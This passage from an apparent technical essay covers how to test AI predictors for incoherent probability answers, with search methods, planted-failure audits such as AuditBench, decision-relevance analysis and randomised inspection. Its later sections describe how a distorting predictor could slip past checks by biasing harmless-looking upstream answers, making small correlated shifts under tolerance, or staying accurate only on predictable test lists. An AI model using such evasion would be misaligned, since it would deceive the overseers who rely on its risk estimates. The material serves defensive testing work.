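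The main chess engine Fluri and colleagues tested was Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human. It gives each position a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling doesn't change the game, so the value should stay the same. Among 200,000 random positions of this kind, the value changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Fluri and colleagues also tested three other rules on 400,000 positions from master games, for example that playing the only legal move should not change the value. Large failures were rarer there, but in one, Leela recommended a move that cut its own estimate of Black's winning chance from 68% to 0%.

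Stronger settings made such failures rarer. When Leela examined eight times as many continuations per position, failures on recommended moves fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. Random sampling therefore becomes less efficient as the engine improves, so they also tried a *genetic algorithm*, which breeds new candidates from the best ones so far:

1. Generate 1,000 random boards and score each by the gap between its value and the value of the same board rotated by 180°.
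2. Select the boards with the highest scores.
3. Pair them up and swap some pieces between the two boards.
4. Change each board slightly, for example by moving a piece or by switching whose turn it is.
5. Repeat for up to 20 generations, then restart from new random boards, until the total reaches 50,000.

The table compares this with 50,000 random boards. Each entry is the percentage of boards whose value changed by more than the amount at the top of its column.

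| Method | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Genetic, run 1 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Genetic, run 2 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | under 0.01 |
| Genetic, run 3 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0 |

Directed search found two to three times as many gaps above 0.25 as random sampling and at least eight times as many above 0.75. It found fewer small gaps, perhaps partly because the genetic algorithm scored only the 180° rotation, whereas the main random experiment took the largest gap over seven symmetries. The ratio at 0.75 is rough because random sampling found only about five such boards (0.01% of 50,000). Boards in later generations also descend from earlier ones, so 45 failing boards may amount to only a few separate discoveries.

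A second engine, Stockfish, failed the rotation and mirroring check by more than 0.5 on 1.8% of positions. That is twenty times Leela's rate, but Fluri and colleagues caution against comparing the two rates, because Stockfish reports a win as certain on weaker evidence than Leela does, which makes its gaps larger.

### Forecasts and court cases

For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues put 380 questions, with 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They took most of the questions from an existing dataset and wrote the rest, partly with GPT-4. They did no directed search, so the figures are failure rates on a fixed set. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

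| Model | Negation | Paraphrase | Steady trend over time | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.6 | 30.8 | 42.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too | 2.9 | 17.3 | not tested | 68.6 |

The trend check uses quantities that can only move one way, such as a world record or the number of people who have climbed Everest. The Bayes' rule check compares P(A | B) × P(B) with P(B | A) × P(A), both of which equal P(A and B). Rates in the Bayes' rule column are high partly because the violation is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a gap of 0.04 is enough to reach 0.2. Random variation between identical requests explained less than a fifth of the large paraphrase violations. In the last row, where the developer had fixed only the negation relation, negation failures nearly vanished, while the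 other two columns got slightly worse.

Fluri and colleagues again compared undirected with directed tests on a model that predicts whether a legal case contains a human rights violation, using 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, and did so only when the prediction had been close to 50%. Rewording the fact that received the most attention in the model's final layer flipped the decision in half of the cases where the model had predicted no violation, and in 7% of those where it had predicted one.

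In another legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided on bail for 1,560 suspects, each with ten altered criminal records. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. The rate may be low because the inputs were short and contained only a few facts about each suspect.

### Gradient search when the weights are available

Choosing the fact with the most attention uses information from inside the model, but only to decide where to edit. A tester with the weights can go further, because the residual is a smooth function of the numbers that represent each word of the context inside the network. One round of a gradient search has three steps:

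1. Compute how the residual would change, to a first approximation, if each word in the context were replaced by each other word.
2. Try the few dozen most promising replacements for real, with all the questions in the bundle.
3. Keep the best one that still reads as plausible text.

Without the plausibility limit, the search soon turns the context into gibberish. The search also needs the model's weights, so only the developer can run it on a closed model. Others can search an open-weight model and try the resulting contexts on the closed one, relying on the kind of transfer that Minervini and Riedel found.

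### Proposals from a language model

A language model can make larger changes than single edits, and it can suggest why a bundle failed. The tester gives it the relation, the bundles tried so far and their residuals, and asks for twenty new bundles with a hypothesis for each. A program checks the links, runs the predictor on the valid bundles, and adds the results to the list for the next round. For the grid, the model might suggest, based on two failures, that the predictor gives too much weight to any document signed by an engineer, and write bundles to test this.

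The proposing model can learn from training as well as from its prompt. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an "investigator" model to write a single prompt that makes a target model produce a specified output or behaviour, with success rates above 80%. For a coherence test, the reward would be the persistent residual. The choice of reward matters more with this kind of training, because the investigator will also learn any trick that raises the residual without revealing an ordinary failure.

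Language models tend to get stuck on one idea. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent looking for a hidden flaw in a deliberately altered model succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and often fixated on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. A tester can similarly start several searches from different bundles and share results only at the end of each round.

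A language model can also let a tester compare more kinds of answers. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes a pipeline for moral questions in which Gemini-based agents and human annotators translate free-text answers into formal logic. The pipeline takes three answers per scenario and checks each pair for a contradiction. It would miss a contradiction that appears only when all three answers are considered together, just as small bundles can miss incoherence in a larger panel.

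### A model of the residual that picks the next test

When each test uses a lot of resources, the tester can fit a simple statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next bundle. The choice has to balance testing more of the kinds of bundles that have often failed against testing kinds with little data.

*Bandit* methods, named after slot machines, do this with a formula. The tester sorts the candidate bundles into families and gives each one the score

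share of its tests that failed + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of tests so far and n the number in that family. The next bundle comes from the family with the highest score. After 42 tests on grid updates, the scores might look like this:

| Family | Tests | Failures | Share | Bonus for few tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New suppliers | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| Established suppliers | 30 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
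| Emergency patches | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.93 | 1.93 |

The next test goes to emergency patches, although neither of the two bundles tested there so far has failed. Three more tests without a failure would lower their score to 1.23, and new suppliers would again have the highest score.

If the families overlap, a regression works better. It predicts the residual from features such as the relation, the supplier's record and the state of the review, and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The tester then asks the bundle for which the predicted residual plus a multiple of its uncertainty is highest. Both methods depend on the families or features that the tester thought of. If the failures depend on something else, such as the length of the review log, they will look like noise.

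### Asking a panel and isolating the conflict

The searches so far choose a bundle and then measure it. A tester can also ask a whole panel of related questions and use a linear program to find the bundle with the largest arbitrage profit. The four return bins that Andrews and Sarkar used give 14 events, which include 7 complement pairs and 18 triples in which two exclusive events add up to a third. Asking each pair and triple separately would take 68 calls, while the panel takes 14 and also covers every other combination.

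The program's solution also shows which answers conflict. In the example with the probabilities 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, it included bets on only 3 of the 14 events. Small sets like this are typical, because there is always a best set of bets that uses no more answers than there are atoms. With four bins, that means at most four answers, however many events the tester asks about. There may be more than one best set.

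Large conflicts were concentrated in a few panels. For GPT-OSS-120B, the profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15, and at least 0.01 on 6. A searcher with budget left would edit the three or four conflicting answers in each of those six panels.

The questions can also come from a log of earlier use, if the tester can find the linked ones. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, faced this problem with about 100,000 events listed on ten prediction markets, which makes around 10 billion possible pairs. They narrowed these down in three stages:

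1. Keep only pairs on different platforms, in the same subject category, and with overlapping dates. This left about 10,000 candidates per event.
2. Convert each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and keep the 20 nearest candidates. These included more than 99.9% of the linked pairs that Gebele and Matthes verified.
3. Have a language model compare the exact conditions under which each market pays out.

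The whole process used about 200 million language-model tokens, and about 6% of the events had a linked counterpart on another platform. To apply this to a predictor's log, the tester would drop the rule about different platforms and compare the recorded answers of each linked pair.

### Invalid links and repeated finds

A search for large residuals also tends to find mistakes in the verification, because a false link often produces a large residual. False links can far outnumber valid ones, even after an automatic check. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) looked for logically linked markets on the prediction market Polymarket. They had a language model examine 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US elections. It classed 1,576 as dependent, and an automatic check of its output left 374. They read these by hand and found that 13 were valid.

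Most of the rest were more loosely connected, such as the winner of one swing state and the winner of the election, or came from the model confusing the popular vote with the electoral college. *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets* (2025) points out other differences that are easy to miss, such as the deadline, threshold, jurisdiction, or source that settles the question.

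Gebele and Matthes had much better results, with a false-positive rate below 2%, probably because their last stage compared the full payout rules. Their pipeline and their human annotator still both missed that two markets about the New York weather relied on different weather stations. The final check should therefore come from a person or model that took no part in the search. A searcher rewarded for a verifier's approval will gradually find the bundles that the verifier wrongly accepts.

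Repeated finds are less serious, but they make a search look more productive than it was. In Saguillo and colleagues' data, eight ambiguous markets accounted for 1,469 invalid pairs. Genuine failures also cluster around a few statements, so it is better to count distinct base statements than bundles, and to lower the score of any bundle that closely resembles an earlier find.

### Why the worst of many looks worse than it is

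The largest residual in a search is usually an overestimate. Suppose a predictor has no lasting incoherence, but its residuals vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.34, the figure that Potash measured for Claude Opus 5.5. If a tester asks 1,000 bundles in one wording each, the largest residual in a given direction will be about 3.2 standard deviations, or 1.1. This noise alone would look like a threefold error in the odds.

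The size of the correction depends on the predictor. If persistent residuals and noise both follow a bell curve around zero, with variances τ² and σ², then a bundle with a residual of r in one wording has an expected persistent residual of

r × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With Potash's figures, a residual of 1 shrinks to 0.45 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and to 0.04 for GLM 5.3. This correction may shrink the largest residuals too much, because Potash found that persistent failures were concentrated in a few items, a pattern that a bell curve does not describe well.

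The remedy is to retest the best finds in new wordings and report only the new residuals. The tester might take 20 finalists and ask the four grid questions for each in five new wordings, for 400 calls. This reduces the noise in each finalist's average residual to 0.34/√5, or 0.15. If all 20 were spurious, the largest average would be about 0.3, so a finalist whose average is still 2.1 is real.

Repeating the original wording is not enough to confirm a failure, because a residual caused by an odd phrase would appear again. This matters most after a search that edits the wording, since the search may have found such a phrase. For panels, the tester should average each answer over the new wordings and then compute the arbitrage profit. This profit is never higher than the average of the profits computed separately for each wording.

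### What an empty search is worth

A search that finds no failures does not put an upper limit on the violation rate, as a random sample with no violations would, because the bundles it tried were not drawn from a stated test distribution. It shows only that this searcher found no failure within its budget, so the result's value depends on how often the searcher finds failures that do exist.

The tester can measure this by planting failures. The simplest way is to put a few lines of code between the searcher and the predictor that change chosen answers before passing them on. For example, the code could halve the odds in the direct answer about an outage whenever the supplier is new and the review is clean, which leaves a residual of about 0.7 if the answers were coherent before. Some planted failures should be harder to find. In the earlier grid example, halving the odds in all three outage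 answers left a residual of only 0.1, and a searcher with a tolerance above 0.1 will never report that failure. Gradient searches need failures planted in the predictor's weights, which takes extra training.

If the searcher finds all 20 plants, the tester can be 95% confident that the searcher's hit rate on plants of that kind is at least 86%. Whoever runs the search should not know what the plants are. Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* describes a similar blind test, in which one team trained a model with a hidden objective and four other teams investigated it without knowing what the objective was.

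The largest set of planted behaviours so far comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained them not to admit it. None of these behaviours is an incoherence between probabilities, but the same method would work for planting one. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

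With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best of 13 configurations, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts for the agent to use, reached 58.0%. Without that second model, the same technique did no better than chat. Some tools brought up useful evidence when tested separately but did not help the agent, because it used them too little or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The searcher therefore needs to be tested as a whole.

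These rates tell the tester how much to learn from an empty search. Say the tester puts a 10% chance on a failure of the planted kind being present. After an empty search with a hit rate of 58%, the chance is

0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) = 4.5%,

and with a hit rate of 35.5% it is 6.7%.

A hit rate measured on obvious planted distortions is weak evidence of how well a search would find one that arose in ordinary training. In AuditBench, the best configuration succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned it from example conversations, the gain over ordinary chat was modest, and it largely disappeared when the models were trained more strongly against confessing. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that an Anthropic red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted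 quirks but struggled with subtle ones such as self-promotion.

Comparing the results of independent searchers gives evidence about failures that nobody planted. If one searcher finds 40 distinct failures, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, then the second searcher found half of the first one's failures. If it also found half of all the failures, there are about 60 (40 × 30 / 20). The two searchers found 50 between them, so they missed about ten. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

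The estimate is too low if both searchers favour the same easy failures, so they should use different methods, such as a genetic search and a language model. A change in method can affect which failures a searcher finds. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of conversations produced by Petri, an automated auditing tool. The agent's overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, but it rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on models that defer too much to users and fell from 60 to 37 on a behaviour concerning animal welfare. If neither searcher finds a failure, there is no overlap to calculate with, and the tester has only the hit rate on planted failures.

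## Concentrating tests on the answers a decision depends on

Many of the largest failures that a search finds have no effect on what anyone does. If a predictor gives an outage risk of 0.001 directly and its other answers imply 0.01, the residual is 2.3 in log-odds, but the operator approves the update either way. Answers of 0.048 and 0.052 leave a residual of only 0.08, yet the operator's choice depends on which is right. A tester who cares about a particular decision can work backward from it to the bundles worth asking.

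### Working backward from the threshold

This takes four steps:

1. Write down the threshold at which the action changes, here an outage risk of 5%.
2. List the answers that feed the risk estimate.
3. For each answer, hold the others fixed and find the value at which the estimate crosses the threshold.
4. Test the relations that contain an answer which could plausibly be off by that much.

The grid answers imply a risk of 0.076, which blocks the update.

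| Answer | Stated value | Value at which the risk is 5% | Factor by which its odds must fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(fault given approve) | 0.2 | 0.107 | 2.1 |
| P(outage given approve and fault) | 0.3 | 0.17 | 2.1 |
| P(outage given approve and no fault) | 0.02 | none | none |

The last answer cannot change the decision on its own, because the other two already contribute 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The tester should therefore concentrate on the fault probability and the risk with a fault. The tester can check the fault probability against the answers about the code review and the test log, and check the risk with a fault by splitting that question by whether the backup controller takes over in time.

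The same calculation works on larger models. Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, describe a program that does it for belief networks, which are diagrams of variables with a probability table for each. In their example, people report an evacuation but nobody sees smoke, and the network gives a 50% chance that someone tampered with the alarm. An expert thinks it should be at least 65%. The program finds that changing one number would achieve this, either by lowering the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047 or by raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036. No single change to the numbers for fire, smoke, the alarm or people leaving would be enough. Finding the required change for every number in the network takes only about as long as answering a few ordinary questions.

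A change of 1.6 percentage points in the prior moved the result by 15 points, so small differences can matter a great deal. The odds of both, however, changed by a factor of a little over 1.8. Chan and Darwiche show that relative change in odds is the right measure for bounding the effect of an error. For a yes/no variable, changing one probability changes the odds of the result by at most the factor by which its own odds changed. This is because a change from θ to θ′ multiplies some terms of the calculation by θ′/θ and others by (1 − θ′)/(1 − θ), and leaves the rest unchanged. The ratio of these two multipliers is the factor by which the probability's odds changed.

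The tester can use this to quickly rule out errors too small to change the decision. The odds of an outage must fall by a factor of 1.56 for its probability to drop from 0.076 to 0.05. An error in a single upstream answer cannot flip the decision if it changes that answer's odds by a smaller factor, whatever the other answers are.

### What it is worth to know

In decision analysis, the *value of information* is the gain from learning a fact before making a choice. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) credits the concept to Ronald Howard's 1966 work. To calculate it for the grid, suppose an outage costs $1 million and blocking the update costs $50,000. These costs produce the 5% rule, because the expected cost of an outage exceeds $50,000 when its probability is above 5%.

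With a risk of 7.6%, the operator blocks the update and pays $50,000. If the operator could first find out whether the software has a fault, there is a 20% chance that it does, in which case the operator would still block the update and pay $50,000. There is an 80% chance that it doesn't, in which case the operator would approve the update at an expected cost of $20,000. The average cost is then $26,000 instead of $50,000, so knowing about the fault is worth $24,000.

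By the same calculation, the result of the code review has no value, because information has value only if some possible result would change the action. With the earlier numbers, the risk is 5.4% after a clean review and 17.6% after a failed one, so the operator blocks in both cases.

The same reasoning can be used to decide how much to spend investigating a failed test. If the operator considers the direct 1% and the implied 7.6% equally likely to be right, the average risk is 4.3%, and approving is still the cheaper choice, at an expected $43,000. Finding out which answer is right before deciding would lower the expected cost to $30,000, so an investigation is worth up to $13,000. Grok 4.7, the most expensive model in Potash's comparison, cost $70 for 1,590 prompts, so the three extra questions in the test would cost about 13 cents. The main expense is the engineers' time, which is a reason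 to spend it on disagreements where the two answers fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Reading relevance from a diagram

Some questions can be ruled out without the predictor's numbers, by drawing an *influence diagram*, which shows how the variables in a decision depend on each other. Howard and Matheson introduced the idea in 1981, according to *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* (2013). *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (2013) explains the two types of arrow. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the decision maker will know the variable's value when choosing. An arrow into an uncertain variable means that its probability may depend on the variable or decision where the arrow starts, and a missing arrow represents an assumption of conditional independence.

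In the grid diagram, arrows run from "fault" to "review", "test log" and "outage". "Backup controller" and the approval decision also have arrows to "outage", which has arrows to "news coverage" and the operator's costs. The operator sees the review and the test log before deciding.

Shachter (2013), in *Bayes-Ball*, gives a method for finding which parts of such a diagram can matter. It sends an imaginary ball backward from the costs:

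- An unobserved variable that the ball reaches from below passes it up to the variables that influence it and down to the others it influences.
- An unobserved variable that the ball reaches from above passes it only downward.
- An observed variable stops a ball that arrives from below, and sends a ball that arrives from above back up.

The decision may depend only on the probabilities of the variables that sent the ball upward. In the grid example, these are the probabilities of the outage, the fault, and the backup controller, and the chances of this review and this test log with and without a fault. The ball reaches "news coverage" only from above, so the tester can skip every question about how the press would report an outage. If an audit had established whether the software has a fault, the ball would stop at "fault", and the review and test log would not matter either. The method takes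 time proportional to the size of the diagram, so it works on diagrams with thousands of statements.

Observed facts turn out to be irrelevant to a decision more often than one might expect. In an example from *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013), the decision maker has seen five variables before a decision, but only one matters because the others add nothing once it is known. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh, 2013) goes further, using the shape of the diagram to rank uncertain variables by the value of learning them, again without numbers.

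The diagram is a reliable guide only if its missing arrows are justified. The grid diagram has no arrow from "review" to "outage", so a tester who trusted it would never ask for the risk of an outage given both a fault and a clean review. That question would expose the problem with the predictor described earlier, whose estimated risk after a clean review fell from 5.4% to 1.8%. Each missing arrow close to the decision therefore needs its own bundle, which here compares the risk given a fault and a clean review with the risk given a fault alone.

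Two variables can also matter together even when neither matters alone. In Shachter's example, a contestant wins if two fair coins match. Seeing only one coin leaves the chance of winning at one half, but seeing both reveals the result. A tester who checked one variable at a time would conclude that neither coin is relevant.

### Testing an answer just before someone uses it

A test in advance has to guess which questions people will rely on. A test at the time of use doesn't, because it starts from the answer that somebody is about to act on:

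1. Record the answer, with its exact wording and context.
2. Build a pool of bundles that contain it.
3. Draw some of them at random and ask the remaining questions in separate sessions.
4. Compare the answer with the values that the bundles imply. If any of them falls on the other side of the threshold, hold the action until someone has investigated.

Twenty statements have 23 billion splitting relations, but each conjunction appears in only 20 of them. A conjunction that mentions k statements can be split on each of the other 20 − k. It is also one of the two parts in k relations, each of which splits the shorter conjunction left by dropping one of its statements. Checking P(outage) against all 20 of its relations takes 39 further questions. Larger decompositions offer more choices, with 171 ways to split "outage" on two other statements at once and 969 ways to split it on three.

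Suppose an answer is wrong in a way that makes a third of the bundles around it fail. Ten bundles drawn at random from these will include at least one failure with probability 98%. The rest of the predictor's answers do not affect this probability, so testers can skip questions that no one relies on. The test also uses the real context, with the full review log and the supplier's emails, instead of the tester's imitation of it.

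Potash's results suggest that such checks would pick out unreliable answers. The average error of the direct answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. For Grok 4.7, these average errors were 1.15 and 0.24 in log-odds. The number of alarms ranged from 2 of 130 cases for GPT-6.1 Sol to 32 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Even the Grok answers that passed were off by 0.24 on average, which is enough to make a true 5% look like 4%. Answers that pass therefore still need a safety margin. Bengio and colleagues recommend a similar margin for Scientist AI, based on how far the predictor may be from the posterior it approximates.

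Each answer must get only one round of random bundles. If a flawed answer passes a round 20% of the time, an operator who may repeat the round up to five times can get it passed 67% of the time. The code that runs the test should draw the bundles, keep every result and refuse a second attempt with the same answer. The test must also be fast enough for its use. Taking a few minutes to ask 40 questions is acceptable before a software update, but too slow for a guardrail that checks thousands of steps a minute. Such a guardrail could test every answer near the threshold and a random share of the rest.

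### Safety-query coverage in training

A developer faces the same problem as a tester, because training also samples from an enormous set of questions. Bengio and colleagues describe the training loss of Scientist AI's predictor as an average over questions (x, y) drawn from a distribution π:

J(Q) = average over (x, y) drawn from π of J_(x,y)(Q),

where J_(x,y) is the penalty for a wrong answer to that question. If questions about harm were one in a million under π, a predictor could get all of them wrong and barely increase its loss. The *safety-query coverage* requirement rules this out by setting a minimum weight:

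π(Q_safe) ≥ τ_s,

where Q_safe is the set of harm questions of the kind the guardrail asks and τ_s is a positive number that the designers choose. With τ_s at 1%, getting every harm question wrong would cost ten thousand times as much as in the one-in-a-million case.

The extra weight must not reward particular outcomes, so the requirement also keeps π the same when we relabel future outcomes in a way that the prior does not distinguish. Training then puts more weight on questions about outages but rewards only accurate answers, not a low stated risk or a future without outages. This requirement contributes to the paper's safety theorem, which needs distorted answers about harm to affect the loss.

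Scientist AI's guardrail measures the increase in risk as the difference in log-odds between releasing an output and withholding it, so it needs the predictor's answers for both cases. Suppose the operator blocked any update for which this difference reached 1.5. The risk is 0.076 if the update is approved and 0.01 if it is not, so the difference is 2.1 and the guardrail blocks the update. If the predictor overstated the risk without the update as 0.02, the difference would be 1.4 and the update would pass. Both answers therefore need equal testing.

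The requirement leaves several choices open. Bengio and colleagues give no value for the minimum τ_s, which applies to the harm questions together, so most of the weight could go to a few familiar harms. They also leave the designers to define the harmful event, which they call a very difficult question. Q_safe must include every question whose released answer could change the probability of harm, so whether a question such as "how often does this review miss a fault?" belongs there depends on who would see the answer and act on it.

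### When the predictor influences what counts as relevant

If a tester runs the threshold analysis on the predictor's own numbers, a predictor that distorts its answers can avoid detection. Suppose the honest probability of an outage given a fault is 0.3, but the predictor returns 0.03. The implied risk of an outage is then 0.022, and even certainty of a fault would raise it only to 0.03. The tester would conclude that the fault probability cannot change the decision and drop the questions that might have exposed the distortion.

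The remedy is to judge relevance without the predictor's answers. Engineers can draw the influence diagram and write down plausible ranges from past incidents before anyone sees them. For the grid, they might choose 0.05 to 0.3 for a fault, 0.1 to 0.5 for an outage given a fault, and 0.005 to 0.03 for an outage without a fault. An answer is relevant if, for some allowed values of the others, moving it within its range takes the total outage probability across 5%. All three answers qualify, including the no-fault risk, which could not change the decision at the predictor's numbers. For example, with a fault probability of 0.1 and an outage risk of 0.3 given a fault, raising the no-fault risk from 0.005 to 0.03 raises the total from 0.035 to 0.057. The engineers would also notice immediately that the predictor's 0.03 is outside their range.

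A second model can also supply independent judgments, though models trained on similar text may share the same errors. Relying only on a component trained with the predictor would be a mistake. In Scientist AI, the Explainer proposes the hidden causes that the predictor averages over. A coherent predictor gives the same result whichever causes the Explainer proposes, but a tester who used only those causes would miss any incoherence involving a cause the Explainer never proposes. Bengio and colleagues do, however, require the Explainer to include the truth of a claim as a possible cause when the evidence contains that claim. If the supplier writes that the software has no known faults, the predictor has to assign a probability to that being true.

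### Harmless-looking questions and small shifts

An answer can change the decision even if its question doesn't mention harm. The risk after a clean review is 5.4%, and it depends on how often a faulty update passes review, which the predictor put at 0.5. Lowering that answer to 0.43 brings the risk below the 5% threshold. A distorter could lower it and still answer every question about outages consistently with the change. Changing the answer for how often a sound update passes review wouldn't affect the decision, because the risk would be 5.1% even if every sound update passed. The tester therefore has to repeat the threshold calculation for each answer further up the diagram, not only for answers about outages.

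Changing one answer at a time also understates the danger, because the factors from separate changes can multiply. In the grid example, the risk drops below 5% if the odds in all three answers fall by a factor of 1.36, whereas a single answer's odds had to fall by a factor of 2.1. When ten answers move together, only shifts of less than about 4.5% in the odds of each are certain to be safe, compared with 56% for one answer.

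Suppose the fault probability rests on ten independent pieces of evidence, and the predictor understates the chance of seeing each one in a faulty update by 7.5%, for instance by returning 0.555 instead of 0.6. A tolerance of 0.05 would allow all of these errors. Together they lower the odds of a fault by a factor of 2.2, which reduces the fault probability from 0.2 to 0.10 and lets the update through.

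The tester can calculate the smallest common shift that flips the decision and set the tolerance well below it, which for the three grid answers means well below 0.3 in log-odds. The tester can also average the residuals with their signs, because errors in the same direction add up while noise cancels. A bias of 0.1 is too small to detect in one bundle with noise of 0.34, but the average over 100 bundles has a standard error of only 0.034. Potash found that Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were on average 0.11 lower than the implied ones, and 0.32 lower on conjunctions whose evidence came only in words. Averaging still misses a distorter that shifts both sides of each relation equally.

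### Keeping the list from becoming a guide

A fixed list of relevant questions, or a published definition of Q_safe, shows where a predictor will be tested, so a distorter could be accurate there and biased elsewhere. This is harmless for a given decision if the list covers every answer the decision depends on, because the operator then acts only on accurate answers. It can cause harm if the list leaves out one of those answers, such as the one about faulty updates that pass review.

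For this reason, the tester should reserve part of the budget for bundles chosen from the whole pool without regard to relevance, and should draw them only after the developer has stopped changing the predictor. If 200 of 1,000 bundles are untargeted and none fails, the violation rate across the pool is below about 1.5%. That bound is loose, but the tester can also use these bundles to check the list. When one fails, the tester can see whether its answers could change any decision under the engineers' ranges. If they could, the list was incomplete, and the tester should add the missing answer and the ones next to it in the diagram.

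## Whether a biased predictor can keep its bias where nobody tests

Whether a biased predictor can stay accurate on the tested questions and biased elsewhere depends on whether the tests are predictable and how much the bias affects its answers to related questions. Some researchers argue that the right kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor of this kind.

### Predictable and random tests

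Ten statements about the grid update give 59,049 conjunctions and 196,830 splitting relations. Suppose a tester checks the same 2,000 relations before every release. A predictor that is coherent on those 2,000 will pass every time, even if its answers elsewhere are distorted. This can happen without anyone intending it, because if a developer trains away each failure on the tested relations and releases the version that passes, most of the remaining failures will be on relations that nobody tests.

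Now suppose the tester draws 2,000 relations at random and keeps the draw secret. If the predictor has distorted a single answer, such as P(outage), ten relations are in conflict, because each conjunction appears in ten of them. The chance that the draw includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 10/196,830)^2,000 ≈ 9.7%,

and 30 rounds of fresh draws raise it to 95%. Repeating the first draw 30 times would leave it at 9.7%.

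Thirty rounds take 180,000 questions. Asking every conjunction once takes a third as many and checks all the relations, so with only ten statements it is better to ask everything. With 20 statements that is no longer practical, and one distorted answer violates only 20 of the 23 billion relations. A round of 2,000 draws has less than two chances in a million of including one of those 20, so it helps a great deal to test an answer just before someone uses it.

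### Why the tester has to randomise

Economists and mathematicians study this problem as an *inspection game*, in which an inspector has a limited number of inspections and an inspectee has a reason to break a rule. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces the idea to Dresher and Kuhn's work on arms-reduction treaties that one side wants to violate in secret.

Von Stengel (2014) explains in *Recursive Inspection Games* that the inspector in such a game prefers to inspect if the inspectee is violating and to save the inspection otherwise, while the inspectee prefers to comply if inspected and to violate otherwise. Whatever fixed choices the two make, one of them would do better by switching, so in equilibrium both choose at random.

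Suppose a coherence tester can check m of N relations in each round, and let p_i be the chance that relation i is checked, so that these chances add up to m. An opponent who knows the chances, but not which relations will be drawn, will put the conflict where p_i is lowest. The lowest p_i is at most m/N, and it equals m/N only if all the chances are the same. The tester therefore gets the best guarantee by checking every relation with equal probability. A fixed list guarantees nothing, because the relations left off it have a probability of 0.

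This holds even without an opponent. A tester who doesn't know where the conflict is can plan for the worst location, whether a dishonest developer put it there or it arose by accident in training.

Von Stengel reaches the same answer for inspections spread over time. If being caught ends the game but carries no further penalty, the inspector should make every set of m inspection dates equally likely. The inspector's best strategy also doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectee plans, if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it. This suggests that a predictor's tester can choose a plan without knowing how many answers are distorted.

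Checking every group of answers with equal probability is not the best plan when some distortions do more damage than others. Suppose the tester can check one or two groups per round, depending on the budget, and checks group i with probability p_i. If a distortion in group i does damage g_i when it goes undetected, its expected damage is g_i × (1 − p_i). The best plan makes this expected damage equal across all the groups it ever checks.

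| Group of answers | Damage if a distortion passes | Chance of a check, one per round | Chance of a check, two per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major updates | 10 | 67% | 87.5% |
| Routine patches | 5 | 33% | 75% |
| Staffing forecasts | 2 | 0% | 37.5% |

With one check per round, the plan's worst expected damage is 3.3. Always checking major updates would raise it to 5, because the predictor could distort its forecasts for routine patches, and checking each group a third of the time would raise it to 6.7. The plan leaves out staffing forecasts because a distortion there would do less than 3.3 in damage even if it were never caught. With two checks per round, the worst expected damage falls to 1.25, and staffing forecasts are worth checking too.

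### What to keep secret

The tester can publish the probability of testing each set and keep secret only which sets are drawn. Von Stengel shows that publishing can even help when a detected violation hurts both sides. In that version of the inspection game, an inspector who commits to the random schedule in advance does better, because the inspectee then complies for as long as inspections remain.

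Whether a test plan deters a dishonest developer depends on the penalty. With a 9.7% chance of detection, distorting an answer stops being worthwhile when the penalty is more than about nine times the gain from an undetected distortion. A trained predictor that nobody is deliberately steering doesn't weigh penalties against gains, so only the chance of detection matters in that case.

It also helps to hide which tests have already taken place. Suppose a tester can afford to test only one of two releases, and a developer gains 1 from a distortion that passes and loses 1 from one that the tester catches. If the developer sees whether the first release was tested, there are two options:

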